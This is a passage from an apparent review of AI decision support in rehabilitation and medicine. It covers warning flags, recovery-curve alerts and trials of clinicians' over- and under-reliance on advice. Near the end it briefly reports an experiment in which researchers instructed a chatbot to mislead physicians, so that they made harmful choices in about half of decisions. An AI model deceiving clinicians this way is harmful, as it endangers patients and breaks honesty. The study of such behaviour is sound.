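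Zheng and colleagues stress that these cues show where to look but not why the movement is poor. They tested the system on public recordings of squats rather than in a clinic, and its errors varied more for poor and middling squats than for good ones. Patients who squat this way are the ones a physiotherapist would most want to find, so such a flag needs a wide margin around the threshold.

### When no flag appears

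Penda's data show how much can go wrong without a flag. Korom and colleagues compared the doctors' ratings with the last colour that AI Consult gave for each part of the visit:

| Last colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

Diagnosis and treatment were clearly better in green visits than in red ones, but a third of green visits still had a treatment error. For tests, there was no real difference between green and red visits. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, since pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only slightly more often than chance. Even so, a clinician who assumed the treatment in a green visit was right would often have been mistaken.

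A missing flag is weak evidence for other reasons too. In the example of 1,000 patients, 2 of the 893 without a flag were seriously ill. A system can't react to a sign that nobody entered, and a patient may not mention bladder trouble because they don't connect it with their back. Each flag also covers only one kind of problem, so a check for unusual plans can miss a patient who should be in hospital but has an ordinary plan. If the woman's physiotherapist is worried about her, that is reason enough to refer her, even without a flag.

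The screen's design can make this harder to remember. Penda added a green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. The tick let them move on, but it also looks like approval. A short message would be safer, such as "No warning signs in Monday's questionnaire. Reflexes and leg strength not recorded." The physiotherapist can then see that two checks remain and do them while the woman is still in the room.

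## When should the patient be reassessed and the plan changed?

Suppose the woman with back pain has no signs of serious disease and has begun three exercise sessions a week. Her pain will go up and down whatever happens. At some point her physiotherapist has to decide whether she is recovering slowly or the plan isn't working.

Clinicians could set a date for reassessing the patient, say four weeks after treatment starts. A fixed date is easy to organise and covers patients who stop filling in questionnaires, but a patient who gets worse in the first week has to wait another three. A reassessment triggered by the patient's own scores can come sooner, but somebody has to measure her regularly and know what scores to expect at each point.

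Some services combine the two. *PROMoting Quality*, a trial in nine German hospitals, followed patients after a hip or knee replacement using patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs), which are questionnaires patients fill in about their own health. As *National scale up of PROM based monitoring after joint replacement in Germany* explains, one group answered extra questionnaires after 1, 3 and 6 months, and software alerted a nurse if the answers suggested an unusual recovery. The nurse then contacted the patient. The software sent an alert if the patient's health had fallen significantly since the last questionnaire or had passed an absolute threshold, using limits agreed by a panel of 13 orthopaedic physicians. According to *PROM-based monitoring and alerts reduce post-surgery healthcare utilization*, the monitored patients used less health care after surgery. The comparison group didn't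 fill in the extra questionnaires, so some of the benefit may have come from being asked about their health rather than from the alerts.

### A recovery curve with a boundary

A learned system can set a separate limit for each patient. It finds similar past patients, calculates how their scores changed over time, and uses the result as the new patient's expected recovery curve. It then sets the limit on the worse side of this curve. If the patient's scores cross the limit, the patient is not on track, and the system flags them for review.

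*Neighbors-based prediction of physical function after total knee arthroplasty* applies the first part of this method to rehabilitation. The researchers predicted how quickly patients would complete the Timed Up and Go test (standing up from a chair, walking a short distance, returning and sitting down) after a knee replacement. They based each prediction on the recoveries of 35 past patients who were similar in age, sex, body mass index and test time before surgery. The ranges meant to contain half of the actual times did contain half of them, and were 2.33 seconds wide on average. The predictions also performed well for 202 later patients.

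The same method works with pain scores. Suppose that past patients like the woman started at 7 out of 10 and lost about 0.75 points each time their number of sessions doubled. Their curve falls quickly at first and then flattens:

predicted pain = 7 − 1.08 × ln(session number)

At session 4, the prediction is 5.5. Suppose the prediction error is 1.0, meaning that real scores vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of one point. If the errors follow a bell curve, 80 per cent of patients who are recovering as expected will score no more than 0.84 standard deviations above the prediction. The one-sided 80 per cent boundary is therefore

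5.5 + 0.84 × 1.0 = 6.3

| Session | Predicted pain | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

The woman's average pain in the week of session 4 is 6.8, which is high enough to trigger a review. About one in ten patients recovering as expected would score at least that high. Her score is only 1.3 points above the prediction, and SupportPrim's designers treated pain scores within 2 points of each other as identical. Her physiotherapist should reassess her, but it's too early to conclude that exercise has failed.

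The curve depends heavily on which past patients go into it. The Trier Treatment Navigator, a system for psychotherapists at a university clinic in Germany, uses only similar patients whose treatment went well, chosen from an archive of 1,234 outpatients (Schilling, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020, *Why do patients go off track?*). The system sets the boundary at the upper limit of a 90 per cent confidence interval and recalculates it at every session from the 6th to the 30th.

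A curve drawn from all similar patients, including those who did badly, would be easier to meet. If most patients like the woman improved only from 7 to 6, she could follow the curve and still have a poor result. It therefore makes sense to use a fixed target as well, such as a 30 per cent fall in pain, to 4.9 in her case.

### False alarms add up

At each check, 20 per cent of the patients who are recovering as expected will cross an 80 per cent boundary by chance. With three independent checks, the share who never cross it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. The other 49 per cent get at least one false alarm.

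Real checks aren't fully independent, because a patient who gives high ratings at session 4 will probably do so at session 8 too. So the true figure is likely to be between 20 and 49 per cent, which is still a lot of patients.

A clinic can raise the boundary or wait for a second crossing, with the same trade-off as for disease flags. The table compares three rules over three independent checks. It assumes that patients who aren't recovering score 1.5 points above the curve on average.

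| Rule | Recovering patients with a false alarm | Patients not recovering who are found |
|---|---|---|
| One crossing of an 80% boundary | 49% | 98% |
| One crossing of a 95% boundary | 14% | 83% |
| Two crossings in a row of an 80% boundary | 7% | 70% |

The best rule depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm leads to a five-minute review during a visit the woman was already coming to, her physiotherapist can tolerate a fair number of false alarms, at least until alert fatigue sets in. If every alarm automatically led to a new treatment, the first rule would disrupt the care of up to half the patients who were doing fine.

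### Predicting who will still be in pain

A system can also predict the final result directly, without the curve. *Predicting Pain Response to a Remote Musculoskeletal Care Program* (2024) describes such a tool from Sword Health, the company that more than doubled its therapists' caseload. After each of a patient's first seven sessions, the tool estimates the chance that their low back pain won't respond to the programme and alerts the physiotherapist if it is high. The researchers defined response mainly as a fall in pain of at least 30 per cent. They used the records of 6,125 patients, 35 per cent of whom didn't respond, and kept 30 per cent of the records for testing.

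By session 7, the two kinds of model tested had AUCs of 0.70 and 0.71. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who didn't respond than to a randomly chosen patient who did. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. An AUC of 0.71 means that the model ranks 71 of 100 such pairs correctly.

This is good enough to pick out a few patients who are very likely to do badly. At the researchers' threshold, where 70 per cent of flags are correct, the better model has a sensitivity of 13 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent. Of 1,000 patients, about 355 won't respond. The model would flag about 65 patients, 46 of them correctly, and miss the other 309 who won't respond. About a third of the 935 patients without a flag still won't respond, hardly better than the 35 per cent among all patients. A physiotherapist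 therefore has good reason to act on a flag but can conclude almost nothing from its absence.

The AUC was already 0.66 to 0.67 at session 1, so six more sessions of data added fairly little. One reason may be that patients rated their everyday pain again only at sessions 9, 18 and 27. Until then the models relied on the starting score, the pain patients reported during exercise, and their movements. A physiotherapist can get information the tool didn't have by asking the woman each week how her back has been.

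The tool also lists what contributed most to each prediction. Patients were less likely to respond if they found exercise painful, left more than three days between sessions, performed the exercises poorly, or were anxious. These are sensible things to ask about, but the model can't identify which change would help. A patient may be skipping sessions because the exercises hurt, and a reminder to exercise more often wouldn't address the pain.

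The figures also leave out patients who quit early, because the researchers included only people who had rated their pain at least once after starting. So far, the researchers have tested the predictions only on past records. A trial would be needed to show whether patients do better when physiotherapists see the predictions.

The researchers expect the tool to improve as the results of adjusted treatment feed back into it. But if flagged patients get extra help and recover, a model retrained on their records may learn that such patients do well and stop flagging them.

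### Detecting a change in how a patient moves

A plan may also need to change because the patient has got better. *Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift* (Ramírez-Cruz, Sucar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for both improvement and decline. It works with Gesture Therapy, a set of computer games in which people practise arm movements after a stroke.

The system first learns how a person's movements fit together, such as how speed relates to the distance the hand travels. As the person plays, it takes two of these measurements, predicts the rest from them, and compares the predictions with what the person did. If the match stays below 80 per cent over consecutive stretches of play, the system infers that the person's movements have changed. It then checks whether the person is making the same movement faster or more smoothly, or has found a new way to make it,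 perhaps by using the trunk to spare a weak shoulder.

After the session, a second part of the system, the planner, recommends whether to keep the game, switch to a similar one, move up to a harder type, or go back to an easier type. It learned this through reinforcement learning on simulated patients. The reward was 50 points for an improving trend and minus 150 for low success at high difficulty, so the planner should tend to avoid overloading people.

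Ramírez-Cruz and colleagues tested the system on three healthy adults, who each played for 12 sessions. One physiotherapist watched the 36 real sessions on video and also reviewed 36 partly artificial cases. The physiotherapist chose an action in each case before seeing the system's choice, and the two choices matched in 63 of the 72 cases (87.5 per cent).

Recording the choice first was good practice, but as Ramírez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge, we should expect some agreement because the same physiotherapist had helped set the planner's priorities. They also report that planners trained from different random starting points disagreed in 18 per cent of patient states, so some recommendations depend partly on chance.

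In the real sessions, the match between predicted and actual movements averaged only 64 per cent. If that figure is on the same scale as the 80 per cent threshold, as the paper's wording suggests, the system would often report a change, sometimes only because the model fitted badly. Stroke patients may also tire sooner and improve more slowly than the simulated patients did. So far, the planner shows only that the software can be built.

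### Feedback in psychotherapy

Researchers have tested warnings that a patient is not on track far more thoroughly in psychotherapy. Patients fill in a short symptom questionnaire, often before every session, and the therapist sees the score. Many systems show it next to an expected recovery curve. Therapists seem to need the help. Schilling and colleagues cite research in which statistical methods predicted treatment failure better than clinicians did.

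*Feedback from Outcome Measures and Treatment Effectiveness, Treatment Efficiency, and Collaborative Practice* (Gondek, Edbrooke-Childs and colleagues, 2016) sets out the usual theory of why feedback should work. A therapist who accepts the score as valid notices a gap between the patient's actual and expected progress, and changes the treatment in response. If that is right, feedback should mostly help patients who are not on track, because the others have no such gap.

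The pooled results fit this theory, but the effects are small. Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues (2023), in *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy*, cite the latest meta-analyses, which found an effect size of 0.14 to 0.15 for all patients and 0.17 to 0.29 for those not on track. This effect size is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation. If we randomly pair patients whose therapists had feedback with patients whose therapists didn't, the patient in the feedback group does better in about 54 of 100 pairs at an effect size of 0.15, and in about 58 at 0.29.

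Small effects can be worthwhile when the intervention is cheap. In a British trial with 2,233 patients, which Lutz and colleagues also cite, feedback added about £15 per case, and about 8 per cent more patients reliably improved.

However, results vary a good deal between individual studies, as Gondek and colleagues found when they reviewed 32 controlled studies. In one trial of 413 outpatients, there was no effect overall and none for patients who were not on track, the group that should have benefited most.

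Results from group therapy are just as uneven. *Renewed Feedback-Informed Group Treatment for Patients with Anxiety and Depressive Disorders* (Koementas-de Vos, Tiemens and colleagues, 2024) lists eight earlier studies. Feedback helped all patients in four of them, helped only those not on track in two, made no difference in one, and made results worse in one.

They then tried to improve on this by training and coaching 15 therapists, adding personal goals to the questionnaire, and telling the therapists to discuss the results with the group. The 65 patients did no better than earlier groups who had only the questionnaire. They felt more engaged than earlier groups who had no feedback, but their depression improved less. The comparison with earlier patients is weak, but it does not support the idea that feedback fails only because therapists lack training.

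Koementas-de Vos and colleagues cite a finding that group therapists discussed the scores less with patients who were not on track than with those who were. This may help to explain the weak results, since bad news is awkward to share and a warning that therapists keep to themselves may not change much. The Norwegian physiotherapists did something similar when they kept SupportPrim's treatment screen shut because it conflicted with their plans.

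Feedback could be more or less useful in physiotherapy than in psychotherapy. A questionnaire may add less because a physiotherapist can test strength and movement directly. But many physiotherapists don't measure their patients at every session, so regular scores could give them information they now lack.

### The Trier trial

The Trier Treatment Navigator adds treatment recommendations to this kind of feedback. Before treatment starts, it finds similar past patients and recommends problem-solving, work on motivation, or a mix of the two for the first ten sessions. If a patient later crosses the boundary, it emails the therapist and offers material on likely obstacles.

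In *Prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system in psychological therapy*, Lutz, Deisenhofer and colleagues (2021) randomised 538 pairs of patients and therapists, 335 with the system and 203 without it. The best-known result is an effect size of about 0.3 when therapists followed the recommended strategy.

Nobody randomised whether therapists followed the recommendation, so the figure doesn't show that following it helped. In an invented example, therapists follow the system for 60 easier patients, who improve by 10 points, and depart from it for 40 harder ones, who improve by 7. If the system had no effect, these patients and a control group with the same mix would both improve by 8.8 points on average. The patients whose therapists followed the advice would still look 3 points better off than the rest because they were easier to treat, which is known as confounding by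 indication.

Lutz and colleagues found no main effect of feedback when they compared the groups as randomised, which is the fair comparison. Results varied with the therapists' attitude to the system and their confidence in using it. Lutz and colleagues conclude that therapists can learn from such systems if a clinic introduces the systems well. That may be true, but confident therapists could also get better results for other reasons.

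The design may have hidden some benefit. Each therapist treated patients in both groups, so anything they learned from the system could have helped their control patients too. The SupportPrim trial avoided this by randomising therapists.

The therapists were also trainees in cognitive behavioural therapy. They had at least a year and a half of clinical experience, according to Schilling and colleagues, who analysed 413 patients while the trial was still running. More experienced therapists might have used the system differently, perhaps by overriding it more often, so the result may not apply to them.

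### Giving therapist time to those who need it

A weekly reassessment can also decide how much of a therapist's time each patient gets. According to Neuroscience News, John Piette of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested this in 278 American veterans with chronic back pain, who were all offered ten weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy for pain. The comparison group was offered a 45-minute phone call with a therapist every week. The other patients reported how they were doing in short automated calls every day, and each week a reinforcement learning system recommended a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or a recorded message from the therapist.

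The researchers wanted to show that the flexible programme was not worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. They measured disability on a scale from 0 to 24, where lower scores are better.

| Result | Flexible programme compared with standard therapy |
|---|---|
| Disability at 3 months | 0.72 points lower (95% confidence interval: 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher) |
| Disability at 6 months | 1.24 points lower (2.48 lower to no difference) |
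| Clinically important gain in disability at 6 months | 37% compared with 19% |
| Completed all ten weeks | 82% compared with 57% |
| Therapist time | Less than half |

The flexible programme passed the test at both 3 and 6 months. This is stronger evidence than Sword Health's comparison of caseloads, because Piette and colleagues randomised the patients. It is also some of the best evidence that a learned system can adjust care for back pain without making results worse. But the patients' average age was 64 and 89 per cent were men, so younger patients and women may respond differently.

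The trial can't show that the system gave the long calls to the right people. The flexible group also had daily check-ins, and their weekly sessions were often shorter and easier to fit in. These differences could explain the higher completion rate. To test the system's choices, researchers would have to compare the system with a programme that had the same daily check-ins but assigned the sessions by a simple rule or at random.

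A later trial gives some reason to think the format matters. RheumNow's *Self-Directed Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain* (2026) reports on 764 veterans with chronic muscle or joint pain. Half worked through a programme largely on their own, and half had therapy from a clinician. Christensen's *Self-directed cognitive behavioral therapy may help alleviate chronic pain* adds that the self-directed group had weekly feedback from a coach. After four months, pain interfered slightly less with that group's lives (5.26 compared with 6.23 on a ten-point scale). Neither account mentions a learned system that allotted the coaches' time. Many patients may need less of a clinician's time than standard therapy gives them, whether a person or a learned system allots it.

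### What to check at a reassessment

When the alarm goes off, the woman's physiotherapist needs to find out why she isn't improving. Asking for another pain score will show little beyond whether the first one was a fluke.

The physiotherapist should first recheck the diagnosis by examining her again, repeating the questions about serious disease, and asking whether the original explanation still explains her symptoms. If the pain is now mostly in her groin when she turns her leg, the problem may be her hip, and better back exercises won't fix it.

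The physiotherapist should next check adherence, meaning how much of the plan the patient has carried out. At three sessions a week, she should reach session 4 in the second week. If it took her four weeks, she has done only a third of the planned exercise, and her score is weak evidence of whether the plan works. Her physiotherapist should ask why she missed sessions before switching to another treatment.

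If she has done the sessions, the dose may be wrong. *Predicting Pain Response to a Remote Musculoskeletal Care Program* cites research in which pain above 4 out of 10 during exercise predicted a poor result. If she reports a 6 while exercising, a lighter load is worth trying. If the exercises barely tire her, the load may be too low to help much.

The cause may also lie outside the treatment. Among the Trier patients, stressful life events, low motivation and signs of risk such as suicidal thoughts predicted who went off track. Trouble with managing emotions was the most common problem, but it was also common in patients who were on track, so finding it doesn't explain much. Questionnaires don't always reveal a cause. Schilling and colleagues cite a study of 107 off-track patients in which more than 40 per cent had no score in the problem range on any of four scales.

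The woman's goals may also have changed, or she may be closer to them than her pain score suggests. In a group-therapy study by Koementas-de Vos and colleagues, patients chose up to five goals and rated their progress on each from 0 to 100. If the woman can now lift her grandchild, which she couldn't do at the start, she may want to carry on even with her pain at 6.8.

After the reassessment, the physiotherapist should change one thing at a time where possible and decide when to check again. A useful rule from the Trier system is that a patient who has crossed the boundary counts as back on track only after their score falls below it again and the improvement is larger than measurement error could explain. For the woman, a drop from 6.8 to 6.2 wouldn't be enough, especially as her boundary will have fallen to 5.6 by session 8. If her score is still above the boundary at that session, she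 has done the exercises at a sensible dose, and she is no closer to lifting her grandchild, the physiotherapist should discuss a different treatment with her.

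## When do clinicians follow wrong advice or reject right advice?

Suppose the woman with back pain is still not on track at session 8, and the system recommends switching from exercise to manual therapy. Her physiotherapist could err by following this advice if it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it if it is right (under-reliance). Experiments with written or simulated cases give some idea of how often clinicians make each error.

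### Counting the four outcomes

To measure reliance, researchers record a clinician's decision, show the advice, and record the decision again. The clinician can stay right, change from wrong to right, change from right to wrong, or stay wrong. An overall accuracy score combines these outcomes, so it can rise even when some decisions changed from right to wrong, if more changed from wrong to right.

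In an invented example, clinicians decide 100 cases, and the system's advice is right in 80 of them. Without the advice, clinicians are right in 70 per cent of cases, both where the advice is right and where it is wrong. With the advice, they are right in 95 per cent of the cases where it is right and 30 per cent of those where it is wrong.

| | Advice right (80 cases) | Advice wrong (20 cases) | All 100 cases |
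|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians right without advice | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Clinicians right with advice | 76 | 6 | 82 |
| Change | +20 | −8 | +12 |

Accuracy rises from 70 to 82 per cent, but in 8 of the 100 cases clinicians change a correct decision to a wrong one. If they only change their decisions towards the advice, 62 decisions stay right, 20 become right, 8 become wrong and 10 stay wrong.

Two rates separate the two kinds of error:

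- When the advice is right and the clinician starts out wrong, how often do they switch? Here it is 20 times out of 24, or 83 per cent. Under-reliance lowers this rate.
- When the advice is wrong and the clinician starts out right, how often do they stand firm? Here it is 6 times out of 14, or 43 per cent. Over-reliance lowers this rate.

If both rates were 100 per cent, clinicians would get 94 cases right and miss only the 6 where they and the advice were both wrong. If they always followed the advice, they would get 80 right.

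The benefit also depends on how often the advice is right. If that share is a, and clinicians trust the advice as much as before, their accuracy is

0.95a + 0.30(1 − a)

This is above 70 per cent only if a is above about 0.62. If the same system moved to a clinic with different patients and was right only half the time, accuracy there would be 62.5 per cent, which is lower than without the system.

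Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a similar rise in accuracy, but with harmful changes in about 3 of every 100 answers rather than 8. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Of 736 answers, 498 stayed right, 110 became right, 23 became wrong and 105 stayed wrong. Physicians who started out wrong and were given right advice followed it in 64.3 per cent of cases, and those who started out right and were given wrong advice kept their answer in 64.6 per cent.

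### Experiments on treatment choice

An early experiment on treatment choice found that right advice barely improved clinicians' choices and wrong advice made them worse. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw 5 cases without advice and 12 with it, and a third of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers wrote the recommendations but presented them as the output of machine learning. Five experts had scored each drug as 0 (a poor choice), 0.5 or 1 (the best choice).

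Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice, 0.384 with right recommendations and 0.299 with wrong ones. Chance could explain the gain from right advice but not the loss from wrong advice. Overall, they scored 0.356 with the system, no better than without it. They would have scored 0.667 by always following its recommendations.

The experiment also compared four ways of presenting a recommendation:

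| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo (a statement that the advice used diagnostic codes) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Experts' rules of thumb, such as sedating drugs for insomnia | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when wrong advice was explained using the patient's own features, and this was the only score clearly below the one without advice. Wrong advice with no explanation scored 0.298, and the margins of error overlap a good deal, so this doesn't prove that the explanation made things worse. The scoring is also debatable, because a clinician who disagreed with five experts about an antidepressant wasn't necessarily mistaken.

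With sepsis, as with back pain, nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while using the AI Clinician, the sepsis system described earlier. Some ignored it throughout, some accepted at least part of every recommendation, and others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. A fourth group negotiated, following some parts and changing or delaying others, which a simple count of agreements and disagreements would miss. A physiotherapist who negotiated might add manual therapy, as the system suggested, but keep two of the woman's three exercise sessions.

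*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, working monitors and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician treated six simulated patients, choosing a dose before and after seeing a recommendation. Four of the recommendations were safe, and two were extreme over- or underdoses. When asked whether they would stop the system from giving its dose automatically, physicians said yes for 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The 92 per cent in the paper's abstract also counts physicians who asked for a second opinion.

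So these physicians could tell good advice from bad, but they still failed to stop about one unsafe dose in six. The extreme doses were probably easier to spot than most real errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that other doctors who tried out the cases agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93 per cent of the time. Few physiotherapists would be as alarmed by a recommendation of three exercise sessions a week when two would be better. Festor and colleagues also cite their group's earlier study with written cases, which found that AI advice significantly shifted doctors' prescriptions (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*).

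A newer sepsis experiment is more encouraging. In October 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues reported on 228 American critical care physicians who made six complex treatment decisions with help from an imperfect system. Those who saw a plain recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, whereas always following the recommendation would have given them the best treatment 31.8 per cent of the time. Physicians who saw less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment 42.9 per cent of the time. The gap between the groups suggests that a plain recommendation made physicians think harder about the case, although doing better than the system's advice doesn't prove that the advice helped.

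*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians can discover from experience that a system is wrong, using two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled each patient as either highly sensitive or less sensitive to a drug. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and learned at once whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

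| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Share treated, labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
| Share treated, labelled less sensitive | 56% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug (0 to 100), highly sensitive | 70 | 68 |
| Physicians' rating of the drug (0 to 100), less sensitive | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the second experiment the drug did nothing, yet physicians rated it as fairly effective because they saw most of the patients they treated recover. A typical physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 16 of them recovered. The evidence against the drug was in the 7 or so untreated patients, about 5 of whom also recovered. Physiotherapists risk the same mistake, because many people with back pain improve with or without treatment.

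Vinas and colleagues accept that the task was artificial. Physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, and they weren't told whether anyone had tested the system. But they had quick, complete results for every patient, which is far more than physicians usually get in a clinic.

Physiotherapists have taken part in few such experiments. In *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2020), seven therapists, three of them physiotherapists, judged how well 15 stroke patients performed three arm exercises. The system scored each movement for range, smoothness and compensation (for example, lifting the shoulder to help a weak arm), and compared the weak arm with the good one. Agreement between therapists, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.71 with this analysis and 0.66 without it. Agreement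 is useful when several therapists share a patient, but it doesn't show that their judgments were accurate, because they could all have accepted the same wrong score.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested whether physicians trained in AI still follow its wrong advice. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

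In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the second group. If the errors affected only the three cases with flawed advice, first-choice accuracy in those cases was roughly 29 percentage points lower. About 70 per cent of physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

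The trial compared wrong advice with right advice but had no group that worked without advice. Some physicians in the error-free group were presumably right only because ChatGPT had helped them. The gap between the groups therefore reflects both over-reliance, in which physicians abandoned correct decisions, and help that the group given wrong advice never received.

Experience seems to help, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The table shows how often they rated a mammogram correctly.

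| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the sepsis simulation, experience made less difference. Physicians with at least five years in intensive care stopped 83 per cent of unsafe recommendations and junior physicians stopped 79 per cent, a gap that chance could explain. But juniors asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for seniors. Juniors either stopped or sought a second opinion on 94 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, and seniors on 91 per cent. Second opinions are a safeguard only when a colleague is available, and a physiotherapist working alone may not have one.

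In an experiment by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, 225 physicians made harmful choices in 2 per cent of decisions with an honest chatbot and 49 per cent with one that researchers had instructed to mislead them. Experience did not clearly protect physicians from being misled.

### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

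One reason clinicians follow wrong advice is that the system's earlier advice was right. In the mammography study, the first ten suggestions were all correct because the researchers wanted radiologists to trust the system before it began making mistakes. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tests language models for harmful medical advice, says more generally that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the errors that remain.

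Trusting a system that is more accurate than the clinician can be reasonable. Suppose a clinician and a system choose between two treatments, the clinician is right 70 per cent of the time and the system 95 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases they will disagree about 32 times, and the system will be right in 28 or 29 of those disagreements. A clinician who always defers will therefore usually be right to do so. The three or four exceptions are hard to identify, and doing so requires information the system lacks, such as how a patient winced when she bent forward.

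People also defer more to advice that is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a problem for treatment recommendations, which are harder to check than most diagnoses.

Low confidence probably matters too. In the sepsis simulation, the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to be those who asked for help. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent of those who considered themselves extremely familiar with it. Clinicians more familiar with machine learning were more confident but slightly less accurate.

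There is little evidence on time pressure. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained over-reliance in aviation, medicine and the military as a problem of limited attention. If they are right, hurried clinicians should over-rely on advice more often. But Festor and colleagues put no time pressure on their physicians, and they acknowledge that a simulation can't reproduce the competing demands of a real ward. A therapist with 129 patients could well do worse than the physicians in these experiments.

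### Do explanations protect clinicians?

Developers often add explanations, hoping that clinicians will notice bad reasoning. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested this on 257 medical students in China. Each student chose medicines for 15 written cases and spread 100 percentage points over five options, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice was right 73 per cent of the time. Half of the students saw it with an explanation and half without.

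Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The average effect was still positive:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

Khanna and colleagues argue that people expect a good explanation to signal a good answer, but a language model can write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. Expressing doubt didn't help. Explanations of wrong advice did more harm when the advice gave probabilities, such as 70 per cent for one drug and 30 per cent for another (6.6 points), than when it simply named a drug (3.1 points).

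Explanations were most harmful to students who were skilled but unsure of themselves. They helped these students by 3.6 points when the advice was right and hurt them by 12.4 points when it was wrong. With advice of this quality, these students would have done slightly better without explanations. Explanations helped weaker, overconfident students the most.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached the more favourable conclusion that explanations help physicians identify and correct a model's errors. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with or without help from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those with no help, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

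The study's figures give limited support for that claim. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80 per cent of cases, compared with 75), so some radiologists had better advice. In the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer about 30 per cent of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25 to 31 per cent without it. A list of five possible diagnoses did worst. When its first choice was wrong, radiologists gave the same answer in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, even though such a list is supposed to keep doctors open to other diagnoses.

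Like explanations, sources can help physicians reject wrong advice or lead them to accept it. In the dermatology study, physicians who thought that none of the sources supported a wrong answer kept their own right answer 23 times out of 25. When they thought at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own only 8 times out of 23. The study didn't randomise physicians' opinions of the sources, so some may have judged a source generously because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, checking sources seems to protect physicians from a wrong answer only when they can see that the sources don't support it, and otherwise to make them more likely to accept it.

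Other studies had similar results. Intensive care clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* felt more confident with explanations but agreed with the system about as often as without them. In the sepsis simulation, eye-tracking worked for 19 of the 38 physicians. These physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look longer at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians a model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect of its biased answers on them. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI advice still made clinicians less accurate when pictures showed the basis for it.

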